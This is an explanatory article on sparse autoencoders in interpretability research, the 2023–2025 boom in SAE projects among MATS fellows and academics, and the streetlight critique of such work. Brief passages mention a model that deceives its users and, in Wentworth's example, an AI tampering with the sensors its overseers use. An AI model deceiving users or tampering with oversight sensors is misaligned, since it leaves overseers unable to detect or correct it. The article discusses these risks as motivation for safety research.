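# The sparse autoencoder boom in AI safety training programs and academia, and the streetlight critique

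## What sparse autoencoders, research fellowships and the streetlight effect are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can understand. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal activity and weights. Between 2023 and early 2025, a large share of the people entering this field worked on SAEs, some at universities and others in short fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with senior mentors.

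People in the field disagree about whether this was a good use of the newcomers' time. Critics say the newcomers chose SAEs because such projects were easy to start and publish, and that the work did little to make AI systems safer. They compare the newcomers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, instead of where he dropped them, because the light is better there. Some defenders reply that the projects trained researchers, and others that the method was a sound bet at the time.

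### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to study the model is to look at which texts make each neuron fire.

That mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a very small language model with 512 such neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older image-recognition network, Inception v1, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. When one fires, researchers learn very little about what the model is processing.

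The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations (a particular pattern across many neurons) rather than its own neuron. A plane has only two perpendicular directions. Any extra direction overlaps with them, so activity along one partly registers as activity along another. A space of several hundred dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions while keeping the overlaps small. Small overlaps do little harm if few concepts are active at once, and most concepts are absent from most text. Hardly any sentence is about DNA, Hebrew and contract law together, for example. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats high sparsity as a requirement, because without it, interference between overlapping directions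 would cancel the benefit of representing more concepts.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review with 29 authors, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether the idea is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Lower loss is better, so training produces the neuron that fires on both inputs, even though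 nothing is in superposition. The team had tried to build models with readable neurons from the start, but reasoning like this and failed experiments persuaded them to leave the model as it was and look for the directions afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Mathematicians knew this search long before language models, as sparse dictionary learning: given a great many vectors, find a set of directions such that each vector is roughly a sum of only a few of them. An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each entry in the dictionary is:

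fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights for entry i, b and cᵢ are offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Training sets all of these numbers. An entry in the dictionary is a latent, and the hope is that each latent stands for one concept. (Many papers say "feature" instead, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that people use that word for several different ideas.) The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

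x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a vector of length one, and the number of latents, m, is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents for their 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

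The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the latents' activity multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that with no penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. A very high λ switches off so many latents that information is lost.

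A toy example shows what the penalty does. A model has two neurons, and the dictionary has three latents: A with direction (1, 0), B with direction (0, 1), and C with direction (0.6, 0.8). There are no offsets, λ is 1, and the activation to rebuild is (3, 4).

| Active latents | Rebuilt activation | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A at 3, B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
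| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

A and B together rebuild the activation perfectly, and so does C alone, but C costs 5 where the pair costs 7. So training moves toward the single latent. (This is also why the directions must have length one. If C could be ten times as long, its activity could be ten times smaller and the penalty would shrink for free.)

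The last row of the table shows that the loss is lowest when C is a little weaker than it should be, so the penalty distorts the strength of latents as well as their number. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several later designs that deal with sparsity differently. One of them, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input.

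The toy case also shows a limitation of sparse autoencoders. Training selects C because it gives the lowest loss, but the loss contains no information about how the model uses the activation. Training would still select C if the model had stored A and B as two separate concepts that happened to occur together at strengths 3 and 4.

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary during training. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors, then examined which texts made each latent most active and how each latent changed the model's predictions. Anthropic, the AI company where the team worked, lists latents for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements in its plain-language summary, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. A human evaluator scored the latents as much easier to interpret than neurons, without knowing which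 were which.

This method raised hopes for safety because, if scaled up, it might give researchers a nearly complete list of a model's concepts without their having to say in advance what they were looking for. Bricken and colleagues mention watching a network for the activation of a particular latent, and changing its behaviour in predictable ways by turning latents up or down. A model that deceives its users might have an internal representation of doing so. If it did, a complete dictionary would contain a latent for it, and a developer could watch that latent even without a confirmed example of the deception. That would be a safety payoff, meaning a contribution to detecting, preventing or correcting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It depends on the dictionary being close to complete, and on the model representing deception as a direction that an SAE can find.

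### Simpler tools, and how to tell whether a method works

Researchers already had ways to study a model's internal activity that needed less computing power. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to detect one chosen property. To detect harmful requests, for instance, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, record the model's activations on each, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the harmful ones. But someone has to define the property and label the data, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can therefore only find concepts that people were already looking for. Because a probe detects correlation, it may also pick up a property that is present in the activations but that the model never uses.

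A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, as it generates text, to change its behaviour. They often compute it by averaging the activations on texts that have some quality, such as politeness, and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. Researchers can also steer a model with the direction of an SAE latent, so the two methods compete.

A baseline is the simpler method that a new method must beat to show it adds something. If an SAE-based detector catches 90% of harmful requests but a probe trained on the same labelled examples catches 95%, the SAE hasn't shown an advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues want SAEs compared with supervised probes on the original activations when the task is detecting a known property, and with directly computed directions when the task is controlling behaviour. They add that a reusable dictionary may still help with exploration,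 where nobody has fixed the target yet. A probe can't serve as a baseline for a concept nobody has thought of, and success at exploration is much harder to measure.

Detecting harmful requests is a downstream task, meaning one that a person can state without mentioning the interpretability method. Much SAE research has instead relied on proxy metrics, which are easy to compute and stand in for usefulness. Two examples are reconstruction error and the average number of active latents per input. A somewhat more demanding metric is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

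Proxy metrics can also improve without the SAE becoming more useful. A dictionary with one latent for every activation in the data would reconstruct each activation perfectly with exactly one latent active, but it would explain nothing because it would just be a copy of the data. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had spent quite some time looking for a single, easy measure of whether an SAE was working and had not found a satisfactory one.

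### How a MATS fellowship works

MATS began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, and during the boom it called its participants scholars. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 63 fellows, chosen from 429 applicants, worked under 20 mentors that winter. Nearly half the fellows were still students. MATS chose the mentors, who then picked their own fellows, often using demanding test questions.

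The main research phase ran in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March, a little under ten weeks. Fellows received a stipend of $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, along with housing and office space. Mentors met their fellows at least once a week, and the median fellow got about two hours of a mentor's time per week. Research managers on the MATS staff held further check-ins and helped when a project got stuck. Mentors most often shaped the fellow's choice of project, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. Halfway through, each fellow submitted a research plan that had to name a danger from AI and explain how the project would help address it. The phase ended with a symposium where each fellow gave a ten-minute talk.

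Fellows could then apply for an extension, which ran from April to July that year. Fifty applied and MATS accepted 36, based partly on their mentors' endorsements and partly on their research plan grades. MATS expected fellows to turn their projects into publications during these months. Other programs were similar. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship that winter and paid the same rate.

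The format has changed only slightly since. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks and includes at least an hour a week with a mentor, a research plan midway and a symposium at the end. MATS announced a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, for the cohort that finished on 4 December 2026. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it offers $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. The extension has grown to between six and twelve months.

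Ten weeks is a short time for someone new to a field to find a question, learn the tools, run experiments and prepare a talk, so the schedule favours projects that have ready-made software and are likely to produce a result on time. The extension eases this constraint considerably. MATS (2026) reported that about 75% of fellows continue, and estimated that the extension makes up around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. Extensions were shorter in the boom years, so the time limit probably mattered more then.

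### The drunk, the keys and the streetlight

In the usual version of the joke, a policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The man says he dropped them in the park, but this is where the light is. The story is at least a century old. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, traced it to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man who has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square.

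The New Republic's *Big Data's Streetlight Effect* defines the streetlight effect in science as the tendency of researchers to study what is easy to study. In human genetics, for example, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* that they could predict how many papers a gene attracts largely from a small set of its physical, chemical and biological properties. Many of these properties affect how easy a gene is to work with in the laboratory. In *Human genes*, a commentary on the study, Dunham (2018) notes that the 16% of genes that already had publications before 1991 accounted for 49% of the publications in 2015.

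The popular genes deserved some of that attention, since they are somewhat more likely to matter in disease, but research was much more concentrated on them than this could explain. Still, studying a familiar gene can lead to new discoveries, as Dunham's own example shows. As a graduate student he worked on a gene called C4, whose role in the immune system seemed well established. Nearly thirty years later, other researchers showed that variation in C4 contributes to schizophrenia.

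*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which perfectly rational people fall into the streetlight effect, so laziness and careerism aren't needed to explain it. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how. Each of five projects has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. At least five researchers each choose a project in each of two rounds. The results become public after each round, and any number of researchers can get the full value of the same project. If nobody knows what any project is worth at the start, the researchers spread out over all five in the first round and all move to the best one in the second. Each researcher gets an average total of about 11 over the two rounds, and the group finds a project worth 10 about two times in three.

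Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project yields 5. A researcher who tries something else can expect 3 this round, which is 2 less, and has a one in five chance of finding a project that yields 5 more next round, which is worth 1 on average. Each researcher does better by staying with the known project, so they all stay, each gets 10 in total, and nobody learns whether a better project existed. The loss arises because each researcher ignores how much the others would gain from an experiment, including one that fails.

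Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested the model in an online experiment. Revealing a middling option in advance cut the chance of finding the best one by 56%. Revealing a poor option had no significant effect, because players avoided it. The team saw a similar pattern in research on 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where early work had found a promising but second-rate gene than for those where it had found only weak candidates. On this account, a fairly good topic can make a breakthrough less likely by keeping researchers working on it.

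Sharkey and colleagues use the heading "Streetlight Interpretability" for a criticism of circuit discovery, the attempt to trace which parts of a model carry out a given task. They say researchers deliberately picked tasks that were simple to define and study, which made the method look easier to apply than it is. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has used the streetlight story to criticize much of AI safety research.

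Whether searching in the light is a mistake depends on what the searcher knows. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, separates two situations that people tend to confuse. Searching under the lamp wastes time if the searcher knows the wallet is in the dark alley, but it is a good way to start if they have no idea where it fell and are ready to try the alley later. Whether the critique applies to SAEs therefore depends on what researchers had reason to believe in 2023 about where the safety benefits lay, and on how readily they moved on once the results came in.

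## How sparse autoencoders became the usual newcomer project

The boom grew out of two papers published about three weeks apart in the autumn of 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in early October. MATS lists Cunningham as a fellow, and Lee Sharkey, the last author on the September paper, was a MATS mentor. Work on the method had begun earlier. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers share early results, includes an interim report from December 2022.

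Cunningham's team tested their latents in two ways. They first used an automated method to score how easy the latents were to interpret. In this method, a second language model reads texts on which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and uses that description to predict where the latent will be active in other texts. More accurate predictions give the latent a higher score. The SAE's latents scored higher than directions the team found by other methods.

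The other test used a standard task called indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. The team intervened on latents and observed how the answer changed. This let them locate the activity responsible for the answer more finely than earlier ways of splitting up activations had allowed.

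Neither paper's method needed labelled data, and Bricken and colleagues had used a tiny model, so people outside the large companies could repeat the work. On 23 October, less than three weeks after the Anthropic paper, Neel Nanda posted an open-source replication with commentary. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and was already a MATS mentor. Newcomers that autumn could see that a recent fellow and a leading laboratory were publishing on the same method, and they could download code to try it.

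### How large the boom was

No published figure shows how many newcomers worked on SAEs. The closest ones cover mechanistic interpretability as a whole. In MATS's summer 2023 program, about a fifth of the final projects involved mechanistic interpretability and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* by Rocket, Gil and colleagues. The program's research phase ended on 1 September, two weeks before Cunningham's paper, so these figures describe MATS just before the boom.

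By the following winter the order had changed. Rocket and colleagues report that mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the talks at the closing symposium, and interpretability of any kind in 52%. Interpretability filled the first of the symposium's two days. In the discussion below the retrospective, Nanda put the share of fellows doing interpretability at 44%, and another participant put evaluations and demonstrations at 18%.

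The two cohorts aren't perfectly comparable because most of the winter mentors were new. With about 60 fellows in each cohort, a few mentors could also shift these percentages a lot. Still, a rise from a fifth to more than a third in six months is large.

MATS lists 31 papers for its summer 2024 cohort, which had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors. Judging by their abstracts, eight are about SAEs and another six are about other kinds of mechanistic interpretability, so SAEs made up about a quarter of the papers and more than half of those on mechanistic interpretability. This count is rough, and the list leaves out projects that never became papers and includes some work that fellows did after the program. But it suggests that SAEs were the usual project for newcomers to interpretability, though not for newcomers to AI safety in general.

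In *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at the NeurIPS conference, Nanda (2024) described the method as "a big focus" of recent work in the field. When he opened applications for the next summer program in early 2025, he told applicants that he had mainly been interested in SAE projects in previous rounds.

Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a 2025 overview of AI safety research, estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents across the field work on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs. (Two people working half-time count as one full-time equivalent.) The estimate includes experienced staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is not a count of newcomers. Rocket and colleagues estimate that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers in early 2024. If that number still held in 2025, between a tenth and a fifth of them would have been working on sparse coding,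 but the field had probably grown by then, which would make the share smaller.

Sparse autoencoder work is harder to measure at universities, because no one appears to have published a yearly count of papers with "sparse autoencoder" in the title or abstract. The table below gives the nearest substitutes, from Lamsiyah and colleagues and from Khanbayov and Kurban's *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

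| Year | SAE studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey | Mechanistic interpretability papers at five conferences | All papers at those conferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 | 13 | 12,121 |
| 2024 | 18 | 27 | 14,399 |
| 2025 | 53 | 100 | 19,800 |
| 2026 | 66 (to 12 October) | no count | no count |

Lamsiyah and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and an archive of language-technology papers for terms such as "sparse autoencoders" and "dictionary learning". They collected 199 records, merged duplicates, dropped studies outside their scope and kept 138. They rightly warn readers not to treat the yearly totals as a growth curve. Their search concentrated on 2024 to 2026, and they dated each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2025 counts under 2025.

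Khanbayov and Kurban used a more uniform method but covered a broader topic. They used software to extract keywords from the titles and author-supplied keyword lists of 80,814 papers from the main programs of five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers tagged as mechanistic interpretability rose almost eightfold, while the total number of papers rose by 63%. The count excludes workshop papers, which matter here because workshops usually accept shorter, less finished work than the main conference and so suit beginners.

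Even after this growth, the topic was small enough that most AI researchers could easily have missed it. It accounted for only one paper in 200 at the five conferences in 2025, while reinforcement learning had about 1,200 papers that year. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found only 23 publications from 2024 in a database search for "mechanistic interpretability", up from 9 in 2023 and 3 in 2022.

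Beginners may have been more enthusiastic than these totals suggest. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes someone who had recently asked researchers not yet in a PhD program which area excited them most, and "overwhelmingly the answer was" mechanistic interpretability. This is an anecdote, and those researchers may have come from circles where the topic was already popular.

Academic studies also kept appearing after early 2025. Some of this is delay, because a project from 2024 may take a year or more to reach a conference. Delay is a weaker explanation for the 66 studies from roughly the first nine months of 2026, because many of them apply SAEs to models or problems that hardly anyone used them on during the boom. Eleven of the 66 are about speech or models that handle both images and text, compared with one in 2025 and none before that. Academic work on SAEs seems to have spread into new areas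 after the first rush of AI safety newcomers.

### What a typical project looked like

A newcomer usually began with an open model, whose weights anyone can download. They trained SAEs on its activations or downloaded SAEs that somebody else had trained. They could then change the SAE's design and show that some score improved, or use an existing SAE to study one behaviour of the model. Either project could become a workshop paper or, with more work, a main conference paper.

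*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), one of the papers that MATS lists, modifies an existing design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each token. Two fellows, Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann, wrote the paper with Nanda. TopK is wasteful because some tokens are more complicated to represent than others. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more latents and simple ones fewer.

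A made-up example with two tokens and a limit of two latents per token shows the effect. The first token's latents have strengths 6, 5 and 4, and the second token's have strengths 3, 1 and 1. The latents are perpendicular, and all six together would rebuild the two activations exactly.

| Design | Kept for first token | Kept for second token | Dropped | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
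| TopK | 6, 5 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| BatchTopK | 6, 5, 4 | 3 | 1, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Both designs use two latents per token on average, but BatchTopK rebuilds the activations much more accurately. In this simplified setting it can never do worse, since it picks the strongest latents from the whole batch and TopK's choice is always one of the options. (One complication is that a token's latents would then depend on whatever other text happened to be in the batch. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that BatchTopK therefore uses an estimated threshold once training is over.)

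Real SAEs are messier, so the fellows tested the idea on two small models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK consistently reconstructed activations better than TopK, and about as well as JumpReLU, a leading design that learns a separate activation threshold for its latents. It was also more convenient than JumpReLU, because researchers can set the average number of active latents directly instead of running a compute-intensive search for the right settings. The fellows published their code, and BatchTopK later became standard in open-source SAEs, according to the interpretability researcher agarriga in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. Other SAE researchers therefore found the project useful, but this doesn't show how much better reconstruction scores matter to anyone else.

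The cohort's other seven SAE papers applied the formula in varied ways. Two more proposed new designs. One, Switch SAEs, divides a large dictionary among several smaller SAEs and sends each activation to one of them, which reduces the computation needed for training. Three papers were about how to evaluate an SAE. One of them used models trained on records of chess and Othello games, because the right concepts in a board game, such as a knight on a particular square, can be listed in advance.

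The remaining two were case studies. One team tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models by suppressing the relevant latents. The other studied why models hallucinate and found directions that indicate whether a model recognizes the person or film in a question. Steering with these directions could make the model refuse questions about people it recognized, or invent details about people it didn't.

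Six of the eight papers were mainly about SAEs themselves, and the other two used SAEs to study or change something else. Lamsiyah and colleagues' wider collection is less lopsided. They class 61 of their 138 studies as mainly about dictionary design or methods for working with latents, and 17 as mainly about safety and alignment. Of the 18 studies from 2024, nine are in the first category and two are in the second.

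All this was cheap by the standards of AI research. A model with two billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An SAE with 16,000 latents, for activations that are 2,000 numbers long, adds only about 64 million weights, split evenly between its encoder and decoder. Both fit comfortably on one graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that AI researchers rent by the hour. A model with 405 billion weights needs about 810 gigabytes, or at least eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Nanda warned applicants in 2025 that the most interesting behaviour tends to occur in models of that size, but advised people without experience not to try running one. Outsiders can't record activations at all from models whose developers keep the weights private.

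### Free tools and the pull of the laboratories

Nobody seems to have surveyed newcomers about why they chose SAEs, so any explanation has to combine records of how the programs worked with guesses about how people responded. The records of free tools mostly cover what existed and when.

Bricken and colleagues had trained their own SAEs and built displays to inspect the latents. A newcomer doing all of this alone could spend much of a ten-week program on it. By the summer of 2024, newcomers no longer had to. LessWrong posts had announced Neuronpedia, a website for looking up latents and the texts that activate them, on 25 March 2024, and SAE-VIS, a tool for producing displays for inspecting latents, six days later. SAELens, a free software library, let people train SAEs or load published ones with a few lines of code.

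In August 2024 Google DeepMind followed with Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Other researchers still cite the paper, "Open sparse autoencoders everywhere all at once", two years later, for instance in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). With a collection like this, a newcomer could begin with the case study instead of first training an SAE.

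SAE tools better explain why the boom continued and reached more universities than how it started. MATS's winter program finished its main phase on 15 March 2024, so the share of talks on mechanistic interpretability had already jumped before Neuronpedia's announcement and well before Gemma Scope. (Some fellows had early contact with Neuronpedia, since they organized an event around it that winter.) Older software for studying small models, such as the TransformerLens library, was already available, and MATS used skill with it as an example when it asked fellows to rate their technical depth.

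The prestige of the labs working on SAEs plausibly drew newcomers to them from the beginning. Anthropic's 2023 paper attracted wide attention, and in 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published SAE work on much larger models. Anthropic also used an SAE to find a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, turned the latent up, and briefly gave the public access to the modified model, which talked about the bridge constantly. agarriga mentions this demonstration when describing the excitement about SAEs, but does not call it a cause.

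Many fellows also hoped to work for these companies. When MATS asked fellows which organizations they wanted to see at a career fair in the winter of 2023–24, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the top choices. A commenter on the retrospective pointed this out, and suspected that people want to join the labs because they like the research and also choose that research because they want to join. Nanda replied that it was reasonable for anyone doing interpretability to prefer these companies, since they had some of the best teams.

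The survey isn't conclusive, because only 23 fellows answered and the question was about whom to invite to a fair. But a student who wanted a job on Anthropic's interpretability team in 2024 had an obvious reason to learn the method the team was known for.

### The influence of mentors

The role of mentors is the most clearly documented. Mentors came first and picked their own fellows, so the range of topics was largely fixed in advance. In the summer of 2023, Rocket and colleagues found that about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction, about a quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the other half were somewhere in between. Even those with complete control had applied to a particular mentor and passed that mentor's test.

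For Nanda's test, applicants spent about ten hours, and at most sixteen, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Those who did well enough entered a remote training phase. In the winter of 2023–24, according to Rocket and colleagues, this phase ran from 20 November to 22 December, and 30 trainees competed for 10 places in Berkeley. Another 14 people took part as auditors, knowing they could not advance.

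For the first three weeks, trainees watched Nanda do research live, attended his lectures on techniques including SAEs, and practised programming in pairs. They also read papers together, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, published less than two months before the training began. In one group discussion, they discussed whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all.

The last two weeks were a research sprint. Trainees worked in pairs, and Nanda chose whom to accept mainly by how they performed. The successful pairs then continued their sprint projects in the ten-week research phase. Trainees had a one in three chance of getting in, and they had to find a question that would produce something to show within two weeks. Rocket and colleagues don't record how many pairs chose SAEs, but such a short test favours topics with working code and quick experiments, which SAEs had by December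 2023.

Nanda trained an unusually large number of people. By 2026 he had worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. He co-authored 12 of the 43 outputs that Shallow Review lists under sparse coding, and three of the eight SAE papers from MATS's summer 2024 cohort. agarriga thinks much of the method's popularity came from Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. agarriga says he did not follow the excitement closely in 2024, so this is partly an outsider's impression, but the numbers are consistent with it.

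They also show that Nanda was only one of several contributors, since he is not an author of most of the papers on either list. Lee Sharkey also mentored SAE projects, and groups at universities in the United States, Europe and Israel produced many of the other papers. Newcomers took up the subject willingly. Rocket and colleagues describe strong interest in mechanistic interpretability among both would-be fellows and would-be mentors.

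In explaining how MATS chooses mentors, Rocket and colleagues wrote that the program, with about 60 fellows in a field of about 500 technical researchers, might accidentally steer the whole field if it backed too many mentors with the same style. They judged that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented that winter and planned to reduce its share in the next program.

### Publications and grants

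At the end of the summer 2023 program, 75% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. At the end of the winter program, the figure was still over 60%, higher than for any other obstacle. Fellows had good reason to worry, because the papers MATS expected from the extension were usually their first.

Some evidence suggests that this affected what they worked on. The number of fellows who named publications as an obstacle rose during the summer program and fell during the winter program. Rocket and colleagues took this as a sign that the winter fellows had focused more deliberately on publishable projects, while the summer fellows had repeatedly changed direction or done work that nobody would publish. They said this matched what they had seen themselves. They did not connect it to SAEs, but the share of mechanistic interpretability talks rose sharply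 that same winter.

SAEs would suit a newcomer for several reasons, though this part is inference. A researcher can vary the penalty, the number of latents, the layer or the model, and each variation is a possible paper. A computer can calculate the standard metrics within minutes, without human volunteers or a model that misbehaves in an interesting way. Researchers can also compare their SAEs with earlier ones. Because the method was new, a beginner didn't have to master decades of literature before finding an unanswered question. A project on how a model might deceive its developers had few of these advantages in early 2024, since researchers first had to find or build a deceptive model.

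Funding was another reason to have a well-defined project. When MATS decided which fellows could stay for the winter extension, it also considered whether they had secured outside funding. This usually came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, or from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants for work on AI risk and similar problems. Forty-two fellows, about three quarters of the cohort, applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for the extension, and 30 received grants. Five others already had money they could use. Rocket and colleagues give no breakdown by topic, so these figures don't show whether SAE projects did better than others.

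Fellows did have to think about safety when they applied. Many reused their MATS research plans, which graders had given up to 20 points for describing a danger from AI, up to 40 for explaining how the research would help address it, and up to 40 for planned activities and results. The median fellow scored 15, 32 and 32, respectively. So a fellow with an SAE project had to argue that it was useful and generally had little trouble doing so, which is perhaps unsurprising since Anthropic's researchers were making a similar case in public.

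In the summer of 2023, only a fifth of MATS projects involved mechanistic interpretability. Over the next few months, SAEs emerged as a promising method, with mentors who wanted to work on them and experiments that a beginner could finish in time. Pressure to publish can't by itself explain why newcomers settled on SAEs, since it was, if anything, worse that summer.

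## The streetlight critique

Most people who use the streetlight story against AI safety research don't have sparse autoencoders particularly in mind. The best-known version is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, near the end of the boom. It criticizes nearly the whole field. Wentworth starts from the claim that most researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He asks readers to take this as given, linking to earlier essays instead of defending it in the post. He then offers an explanation of how a field could end up like this, and names MATS as part of it.

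### Selection and flinching

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and join MATS or a similar program. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress, and she moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He soon gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

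Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters. But it is very hard to measure whether someone's work improves humanity's chances, so funding goes to people who are visibly producing something.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this filter can be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. At each funding review, someone working on a hard problem has a 20% chance of having enough results to pass, compared with 80% for someone working on an easy problem. Anyone who fails leaves.

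| Stage | On hard problems | On easy problems | Share on easy problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one review | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| After two reviews | 2 | 32 | 94% |

In this example, people crowd onto easy problems even though nobody changes their mind about what is important and no funder prefers easy problems.

The calculation also does not depend on how much the problems matter. If the easy problems were the important ones, it would still give the same 32 people and 2 people. So the model can explain why researchers crowd into a topic, but crowding is not evidence that the topic is useless. Wentworth grants this, noting that the easy things could turn out to be the right things to work on.

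The filter becomes stronger if the survivors choose topics for the next intake, as MATS mentors largely did. If the next 100 newcomers split in the same proportions as the 34 survivors, about 94 would start on easy problems. After two more reviews, about 60 of those would remain, and on average less than one person would still be working on a hard problem.

Selection doesn't fit the timing of the SAE boom well. The share of mechanistic interpretability at MATS jumped from one cohort to the next, and repeated funding reviews work too slowly to cause that. Most of the jump must have come from what mentors and newcomers chose at the outset, although Nanda's two-week sprint did select people faster. Selection seems to better explain why people stayed with SAEs once they had a paper or two.

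Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, and his other mechanism affects newcomers from the start. Carol, his third character, studies the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. In an extreme case, no measurement would reveal that anything was wrong, so nobody could use measurements to fix it. She wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to begin and turns back to something easier within seconds.

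In Wentworth's account, she comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem manageable, or decide that solving an easier version will still be useful progress. She may say that her work is only meant for near-term AI, which will then help with the harder problem. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her treat it as useful.

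An SAE version of Carol might be a newcomer who worries that a model could represent deception in a way the dictionary misses. She has no obvious way to check a dictionary for something nobody has found, but she can easily measure the reconstruction error, and a change to the SAE's design might lower it within a week.

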